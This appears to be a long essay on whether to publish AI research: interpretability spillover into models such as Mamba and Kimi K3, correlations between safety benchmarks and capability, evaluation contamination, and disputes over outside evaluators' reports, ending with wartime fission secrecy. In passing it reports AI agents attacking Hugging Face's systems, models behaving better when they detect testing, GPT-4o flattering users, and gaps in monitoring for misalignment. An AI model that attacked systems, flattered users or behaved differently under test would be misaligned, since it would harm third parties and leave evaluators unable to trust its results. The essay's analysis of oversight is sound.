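Interpretability gave H3's designers a theory of what state space models were missing and a test for it, which is a narrower contribution than people usually suggest. The associative recall test came from a 2016 paper on a different kind of network, and H3 borrowed part of its structure from linear attention, an approximation of attention that dates from 2020 and needs less computation.

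### From H3 to the models of 2026

A 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, called H3 a real-world example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It predicted that H3 and a follow-up design, Hyena, would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. One reader added that earlier improvements had also been credited to interpretability, but that as far as the reader knew, none had lasted in the largest models.

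That December, Gu and Dao (2023) simplified the H3 design, which Dao had also worked on. In their version, *Mamba*, what the model kept in its summary depended on the token it was reading. They took this idea partly from the induction-heads test, which Mamba could then solve on sequences of more than a million tokens. A Mamba model with about 3 billion weights beat transformers of its size. Yet designs without any attention stayed fairly small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts Mamba, Hyena and a similar design, RWKV, at under 15 billion weights.

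In 2025 and 2026, several developers released much larger hybrids, in which most of the layers that carry information between tokens keep a running summary and a minority use full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer counts for Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* gives those for Kimi K3.

| Model | Layers with a running summary | Full-attention layers |
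|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H 56B (Nvidia) | 54 (Mamba-2) | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released K3 in July 2026. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but consistently outperformed the other models. Independent testers also ranked it above every other open-weight model at the time, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 version, Moonshot changed the 24 attention layers and left the other 69 unchanged.

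The 2023 prediction has therefore failed for at least the best open-weight models. It looked safer for a while. *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore*, a survey of attention designs, notes that two other leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, had kept a different kind of attention. Moonshot then switched with K3, and Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that a later GLM model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also uses Kimi Delta Attention. Outsiders can't tell whether the prediction has failed for the strongest closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their designs.

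It is harder to say how much of this success is due to induction heads. Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers descend most clearly from H3. The Qwen and Kimi layers are forms of linear attention, which predates the first description of induction heads, though they also have gates that control forgetting, much as Mamba-2 does. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, 2025), the Moonshot team's report introducing Kimi Delta Attention, presents the method as a drop-in replacement for full attention that performs better.

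K3's strength also does not show how much the hybrid design contributed. Moonshot says K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure also includes the effects of a new way of connecting layers, other design changes and better training data. Raschka warns in *Hybrid attention* that without matched tests, nobody can attribute a gain in speed or quality to the mixture of layers alone.

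There is also evidence that hybrids get round the weakness that Fu and colleagues found partly by keeping real attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined the inside of hybrid models and found that the full-attention layers look up earlier information, while the linear layers help determine what they look for. (This is an interpretability finding that a model designer might well use.)

### Attention sinks

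An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights have to add up to one. Even when none of those tokens is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token in the text, whatever that token is. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token like this, which gets a lot of attention but carries little meaning.

In 2023 researchers at MIT and Meta showed that attention sinks explained a practical failure. To save memory during very long conversations, software would discard the oldest tokens, including those serving as the sink, and the model would start writing nonsense. Retaining the first few tokens solved the problem without retraining. Image models have a related behavior, and adding blank "register" tokens improved their results. Qwen3.5 reduces the need for a sink more directly, with a gate on the output of its attention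 layers that can turn down a head with nothing to contribute.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts attention sinks, register tokens and H3 among the cases in which analysis led to better models, and thinks the full list would be very long. In one such case, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of visualising image networks to find a classifier that set the state of the art. This appears to meet the challenge that Hendrycks issued ten years later.

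But Potts was answering people who dismiss interpretability as useless, and so had good reason to count generously. The list includes any informal analysis, even the trial and error that engineers do anyway. The people who fixed the sink problem wanted models to handle longer texts, so judged by its aim, their work was capabilities research. It shows that understanding a model can help someone improve it, but it is weak evidence that safety researchers give away improvements by accident. A company that withheld its capabilities research would have withheld this work too.

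Potts is much less positive about safety. By August 2025 there was still no success story, and Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering to users after an update. As far as is publicly known, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without looking inside the model. This matters for the trade-off between *g* and *d* described earlier, because a small loss of time is not very reassuring if the gain in safety is also small.

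A reader of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had made that complaint two years earlier, arguing that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities were better and far more numerous than those using it to make AI safer. The reader wanted researchers to study narrower questions that would mainly help safety, such as what a model values. Others thought this unfair to people who are trying to understand models in general and don't expect to produce a safety technique yet. One replied that narrow research also tends to miss problems that nobody has thought of. Interpretability had also produced a few safety techniques, including steering a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

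### Measuring spillover across many models

Famous cases can't show how common spillover is, because people remember the papers that led somewhere. Ren and colleagues tried a more systematic approach to safety benchmarks. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the scores of many models on ordinary benchmarks into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
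2. Find the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is then (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ.
3. Rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. The result runs from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse.

The 12 benchmarks used to measure capability were ordinary ones, mostly of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. A single capability score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so "general capability" is a reasonable simplification. In the results below, a higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model.

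| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28% |
| Not repeating users' opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −67% |
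| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated highly with capability, and that it was hard to tell in advance which ones would. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another, and by that standard ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are also capability tests.

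Sometimes the result depended on which measure was used. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, and across models this second term far outweighs the first.

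These correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on certain safety tests. People often cite them as evidence of spillover, but they don't measure whether work that raises a safety score also makes the model more capable. A developer could correct a few hundred common misconceptions by hand, and its model would do better on TruthfulQA and no better at mathematics, even though the two are correlated across the industry. A third factor, such as money, can also produce a correlation. Rich companies can afford both bigger models and more safety work, so capability and safety scores would tend to rise together even if neither kind of work helped the other.

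The study also left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks, so the results have little bearing on the dispute between Hendrycks and Soares. In a follow-up post, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, the team accepted that the correlations may change as models improve, but recommended them as a starting point.

Later work supports that caution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records they correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answers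 "unsafe" gets an official R-Judge score of 0.69, higher than five of the real models.

Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

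### Training from human feedback

RLHF is the example that stands out most to people who worry about spillover, although it is a safety technique rather than a discovery about how models work. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it from 2017, partly to give AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Critics think its main effect was to make chatbots worth selling, which brought money and competition into AI years sooner.

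Tests that OpenAI reported in 2022 support the critics. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it probably did not know more than the large one. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether doing what people ask counts as capability.

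Defenders of RLHF reply that companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions and would soon have found another way. For instance, training a model to imitate good answers written by people gives much of the same benefit. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, defended it on roughly these grounds in 2023. On this view, RLHF made chatbots arrive slightly sooner, and safety researchers learned a lot from it. The argument depends on how much later chatbots would have arrived without RLHF, which nobody can observe.

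Ren and colleagues' results support the critics only a little. People's preferences correlate strongly with capability, at 79% on MT-Bench and 62% on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If people prefer more competent answers, training a model towards their preferences rewards competence along with good behaviour. Researchers also disagree about what the votes measure. Ren and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment, while *PropensityBench* (2025) uses its ratings to measure general capability and finds almost no correlation (about 0.10) between those ratings and a model's tendency to choose dangerous actions.

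But these figures compare different models, while the dispute is about what the training does to one model. Some of the best base models, which haven't had chat training, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, so a good score doesn't have to come from human feedback. A closer test is the study's comparison of calibration, in which chat models did worse than base models, with an error 11.5% larger on average. Chat training usually includes several techniques besides RLHF, so it isn't clear which of them caused the difference.

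### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An experiment on a single model is much more informative than a correlation. Hendrycks proposes such an experiment, in which researchers apply a technique and then measure both safety and capability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests another, giving a model different personality traits to see whether its safety score changes while its capability score stays the same. If so, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides competence. For RLHF, a developer could train one copy of a base model on example answers and another on human preferences, at equal cost, then compare how much each can do and how much people will pay for it.

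Model designs also need to be tested with and without the parts that came from interpretability. The table of four perplexities in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* is a good example, because it separates the effect of the new layer from that of the two attention layers. Someone would have to repeat this comparison at the size of Kimi K3. Only a few companies could afford to, and they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

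Experiments can't show how soon somebody would have found an idea anyway, but the history of a design gives some indication. Linear attention and hybrid models both existed before H3, which suggests that designers would have built something like today's hybrids without the research on induction heads, perhaps a year or so later. The case for a short delay would be stronger if several groups had reached the same design without reading any interpretability research.

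Researchers could estimate how often spillover happens by drawing interpretability papers at random and checking whether later models use their results. If ten of the 657 interpretability papers in the conference count had led to lasting improvements, that would be about 1.5%, rare enough for the split norm to work well unless those ten were very important. A low rate would not be reassuring on its own, because one success could have a very large effect, as the reader who doubted that earlier improvements had lasted also pointed out. It would also help to know what kind of papers led to improvements. If nearly all of them were general accounts of how models work, as the induction-heads paper was, an author could recognise the risky kind in advance. Both Soares and the people who would judge each paper separately need authors to be able to do this.

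Even a careful count of published cases would miss private use. A company can use a public interpretability paper to improve a model and never say so, and some firms, such as Goodfire, now use interpretability in training itself. The published record therefore gives only a minimum for how much interpretability research has helped to build stronger models. It is enough to show that Hendrycks's "pretty much zero" is wrong for the field as a whole, but the total effect could still be small. Companies could make the estimate much more precise by reporting, after a year or two, which published findings had changed how they build their models. By then, the reports would reveal little that competitors hadn't already worked out.

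## What published evaluations give away, and who controls them

An evaluation includes test questions, a method for drawing out the model's full ability, the resulting score, and sometimes details about weapons or computer attacks. Publishing some of these can spoil the test, improve other people's products or help criminals. Under the split norm, researchers would still publish evaluations freely, because testing a model doesn't make it more capable. Keeping every part private, however, would leave the public with only the developer's word that a model is safe.

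### Scores

The score is the least revealing part of a published evaluation. Competitors can see from it how far ahead a company is, and a criminal may use a high score for dangerous abilities to choose which model to try, but neither learns how to build anything. The indirect effect may be larger, because developers who compete on a public benchmark train their models to do better on it, which steers capabilities research toward what the benchmark measures.

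A score on its own is also easy to misread. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluated language models. Of those they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the full papers on recent models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

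Many of the models were also out of date. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, and for the 746 papers that stated one, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Even so, the published record probably makes AI look weaker than it is, without anyone withholding anything.

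### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to do the best it can. They may give it tools, more time to reason, better instructions, or software that lets it plan and try again. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some agent tasks.

Small mistakes in how a model is tested add up. In an illustration from the same paper, a tester gets nine settings slightly wrong, and each mistake lowers the model's measured ability by 10%. If the effects are independent, the test will show only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model can do. Real settings interact, so this is only a rough guide. Someone who learned how to correct all nine would get about 2.6 times as much out of the same model without further training.

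A good elicitation method is therefore evaluation when METR uses it and capabilities research when a company builds it into a product. It can also help people misuse a model. If a model gives useful help with a weapon only when asked in a particular way, that way of asking is the dangerous part of the evaluation.

Yet readers need to know about the method to interpret a low score, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to bring it out. An evaluator could publish the hours spent, the tools provided and the number of attempts but withhold the prompts, much as Navaie's disclosure ladder allows. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's skill, but they could reject a test that took only one afternoon.

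### Contamination

Publishing the questions lets other people repeat a test and find mistakes in it. It also puts the questions on the internet, where developers collect training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in that data, and it makes a score unreliable because the model may be remembering answers. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the questions has leaked, and that the model gets all of those right and a fraction *a* of the others. Its score is then

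*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

A model that can really answer 60% of the questions will score 68% if a fifth of them have leaked.

When a test measures dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may take unnecessary precautions. Contamination has the opposite effect on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The model looks safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse the requests on the test and still comply when someone rewords them.

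To prevent this, many test-makers add a "canary string", a long random sequence of characters that shouldn't appear anywhere else, to every file. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from 2022, made the practice well known. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. The string can also help show whether a model was trained on such a document. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible sequences of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that can complete one was almost certainly trained on text containing it. That text may have only discussed the test, though, without including its questions.

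Canary strings depend on developers filtering for them and on people including the string when they copy or translate the questions. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, it found that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data anyway, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

Test questions can leak before anyone publishes them, because a company may keep what people type into its chatbot and train later models on it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those samples it used, but an evaluator who wants to keep a test private needs the company's agreement not to store it.

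Outsiders can't judge whether a private test's questions are any good. One compromise is to publish a few examples, and another is to publish the whole test and keep writing new versions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the strongest models did about as well on both.

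Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes. If an evaluator publishes a full test scenario, later models may be trained on it and become better at recognising similar ones. Someone who wants all results published could still have good reason to keep the scenarios private.

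### Tests about biology and computer attacks

Evaluators often withhold tests about biological weapons or computer attacks even when they publish the scores. The answers to a good biological weapons test gather dangerous knowledge in one place, the questions show which steps experts find hardest, and a record of a model passing could serve as instructions.

WMDP, the benchmark that had a correlation of −88% with capability in the comparison above, is public. It tests knowledge related to weapons rather than the most dangerous knowledge itself, and it leaves out questions its developers judged too sensitive. Anyone can therefore run the test, but it measures the danger only indirectly, because a model could do well and still be little help to someone making a weapon.

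SecureBio, one of the organisations that now evaluate Anthropic's models, worked with partners on a test of practical virology in 2025. They reported the results but kept the full set of questions private. Specialists got about 22% right on questions chosen to suit their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44%. These scores are useful to a regulator but not to someone trying to grow a virus. However, a scientist who doubts that the questions measure a dangerous skill can't check without seeing them.

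Biology and cybersecurity tests are often dangerous to publish for the same reason they are informative. The most revealing biology questions cover practical knowledge that nobody has put online, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but publishing them would put that knowledge online. In cybersecurity, a well-known software flaw is fairly safe to use in a public test, but the model may have read how to exploit it. An unreported flaw avoids that problem but is dangerous to publish until somebody fixes it. Cyber tests can therefore become safe to release after a few months, but biology tests mostly can't, because the knowledge they reveal can't be patched.

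### The dispute over evaluators' reports

Outsiders can test a public model without asking permission. To assess an unreleased model, or how a company monitors its models, they need the company's help, and the company may ask for a say over what they publish.

METR had already worked under such arrangements before the autumn of 2026. For a review that March, it read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, including five passages missing from the public one, and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

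Two months later, in a review that Anthropic had invited, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

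In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan immediately. On 22 September, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" but also wanted to protect confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

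Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought the comparison with banks was badly wrong, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It relies on developers for access to models, and scientists elsewhere have dropped questions to keep that kind of access. METR's review in May is evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because the companies choose who examines them. Also in May, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

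On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one of them could take its secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a bar would limit leaks, but it would also stop the same people from comparing two developers, and the field has few qualified evaluators.

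Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new ones while they learned how its models worked.

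OpenAI had already worked with outside evaluators in roughly the way it described. In August, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published an investigation into OpenAI agents that attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand records of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. According to Radar Digital, they maintained that they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, except where the report said so. Although readers of a report like this can see where something is missing, they can't tell how its emphasis changed.

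Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the promised access. The company said it couldn't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would read the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the right to have certain sensitive findings redacted.

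METR published its next review on 20 October, under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. This is hard to reconcile with the company's reply to Reuters a week earlier, since Anthropic had worked with METR before. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of their method after its comments.

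Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But they found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

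Without METR, the public could not have known that the missing examples were unfavourable. But METR could share only its judgement of them, so readers can't assess for themselves how much weaker the monitoring is. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. Publishing them would also have been embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

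### When trade secrets are evidence of risk

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. The overlap depends on the risk. An evaluator can test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon without knowing much about how the company trained it. But an evaluator may also need to judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, so that models may soon improve faster than people can manage. The evidence for that includes information a competitor would value, such as how quickly the company's unreleased models are improving, how much computing power it uses and how good it expects the next model to be.

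METR investigated this question with its new access and published the results on 5 November. It saw measurements from several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and interviewed staff. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR was very uncertain about the cause, but attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

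METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Under the new terms, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

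Anthropic cut nothing when it had a veto but cut a great deal after it had accepted narrower rights, probably because the later reviewers had more access. The reviewers in October had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team saw data from across the company. An evaluator who sees more secrets will have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how far a company has interfered. It is more useful to know which conclusions a reader can no longer check.

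METR found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This redaction is especially important because an economist who suspects that a chip shortage will slow progress can't tell whether METR considered that properly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful in such cases. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for having the report at all.

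Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain everything that Anthropic left out of its public documents. In its public August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

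A competitor probably could not have used those few words of doubt, but they would have changed how a careful reader understood the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. However, METR could publish its criticism, so the arrangement did eventually correct the public version.

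The episode also suggests a way to reduce the overlap, which is to publish ratios instead of the numbers behind them. A company can say its models are improving twice as fast whether their yearly gain on some index rose from 5 points to 10 or from 10 to 20. It can therefore publish the ratio, with an honest account of the uncertainty, and tell rivals little about its position, although nobody can check the ratio without the original numbers.

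### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published some original numbers later that month, in the perplexity record described earlier. (Pretraining loss is another name for log-perplexity.) METR calculated the sevenfold speed-up from those public figures alone. The annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%. Anyone who doubts this can refit the lines, choose a different date for the break, or ask whether 13 models are enough to support two trends.

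Outsiders can't check most of the evidence about Anthropic in the same way. A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into ability, so "seven times" at OpenAI and "twice" at Anthropic don't show that OpenAI is accelerating more. The loss record lets outsiders confirm OpenAI's speed-up but not explain it. The speed-up is striking because, as METR noted, ordinary scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. The team inside Anthropic could look for causes, but readers have to take much of what it found on trust.

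The loss record also has weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on its private code, which reduces the chance that the test leaked onto the internet, but outsiders can't inspect that code for contamination. OpenAI also decided what to measure and when to publish, and could stop publishing if the results became embarrassing. By contrast, METR's staff at Anthropic chose for themselves which evidence mattered. Requiring every large developer to publish the same measurement each quarter would remove most of the developers' choice, but rivals would learn when one another's breakthroughs happened and might look harder for what caused them.

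### Showing the redacted evidence to legislators

A company can also show sensitive evidence to officials without publishing it, as developers in California do when they report safety incidents under SB 53. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

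Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. White's letter had given both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the redactions, and a confidential copy would largely address both if the committee could keep it secret. But the copy wouldn't let independent scientists check METR's work, and members of Parliament would need expert help to check it themselves.

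## What happened when other sciences withheld dangerous results

Physicists, biologists and cryptographers (people who design and break codes) faced this trade-off long before AI companies did. In the five cases below, scientists or officials tried to hold back work they thought dangerous, but they restricted different things in each case.

| Case | What they restricted | Who decided | How long it held | What ended it |
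|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Findings, including basic measurements | American physicists, then the government | June 1940 until after the war | Victory, after which the army relaxed its rules |
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment | Biologists | July 1974 to February 1975 | Agreement on safety rules |
| Cryptography | Papers, through voluntary review | Authors, advised by the National Security Agency | Disputed, perhaps a decade | Growing commercial use of codes |
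| H5N1 influenza | Methods in two papers | Journals, advised by a US government board | December 2011 to March 2012 | The board changed its advice |
| Mirror life | Making a living organism | Scientists and some funders | Since December 2024 | Still in force, informally |

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction that can drive a power station or a bomb. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how a few physicists tried to keep this secret. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would support one. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading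 physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he had in mind at the time.

Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep research on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men had wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

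In February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that he might soon cable to propose secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Germany had meanwhile invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers.

On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing them until it was clearly safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a second American team promised to cooperate, and Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success".

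Joliot refused. He called the plan very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. The service had confused the French result with a different and harmless effect. His team also believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. It also didn't expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

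The French then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Some simple arithmetic shows why the number mattered. If each fission releases *ν* neutrons and a fraction *f* of them split another nucleus, every round of fissions is larger than the last by a factor of

*k* = *νf*,

and the reaction keeps going only if *k* is at least 1. Columbia's unpublished estimate of about two neutrons meant that half of them had to hit their mark. The French estimate of between three and four required only a quarter to a third. (The true figure is about 2.5, which requires 40%.) The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in both Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

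When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and pressed a government committee to act. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

By then Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs extremely few. This mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon, in the form of graphite, seemed the only practical choice. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

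This number was a basic measurement of carbon, much like its density, and it doesn't tell anyone how to lay out a reactor, let alone build a bomb. Yet Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured the same property later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. The secrecy misled friends too, since the British also came to think carbon was an unlikely choice.

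Authors couldn't always tell that a paper was dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote one predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. He hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, because they didn't see that their work was related to fission.

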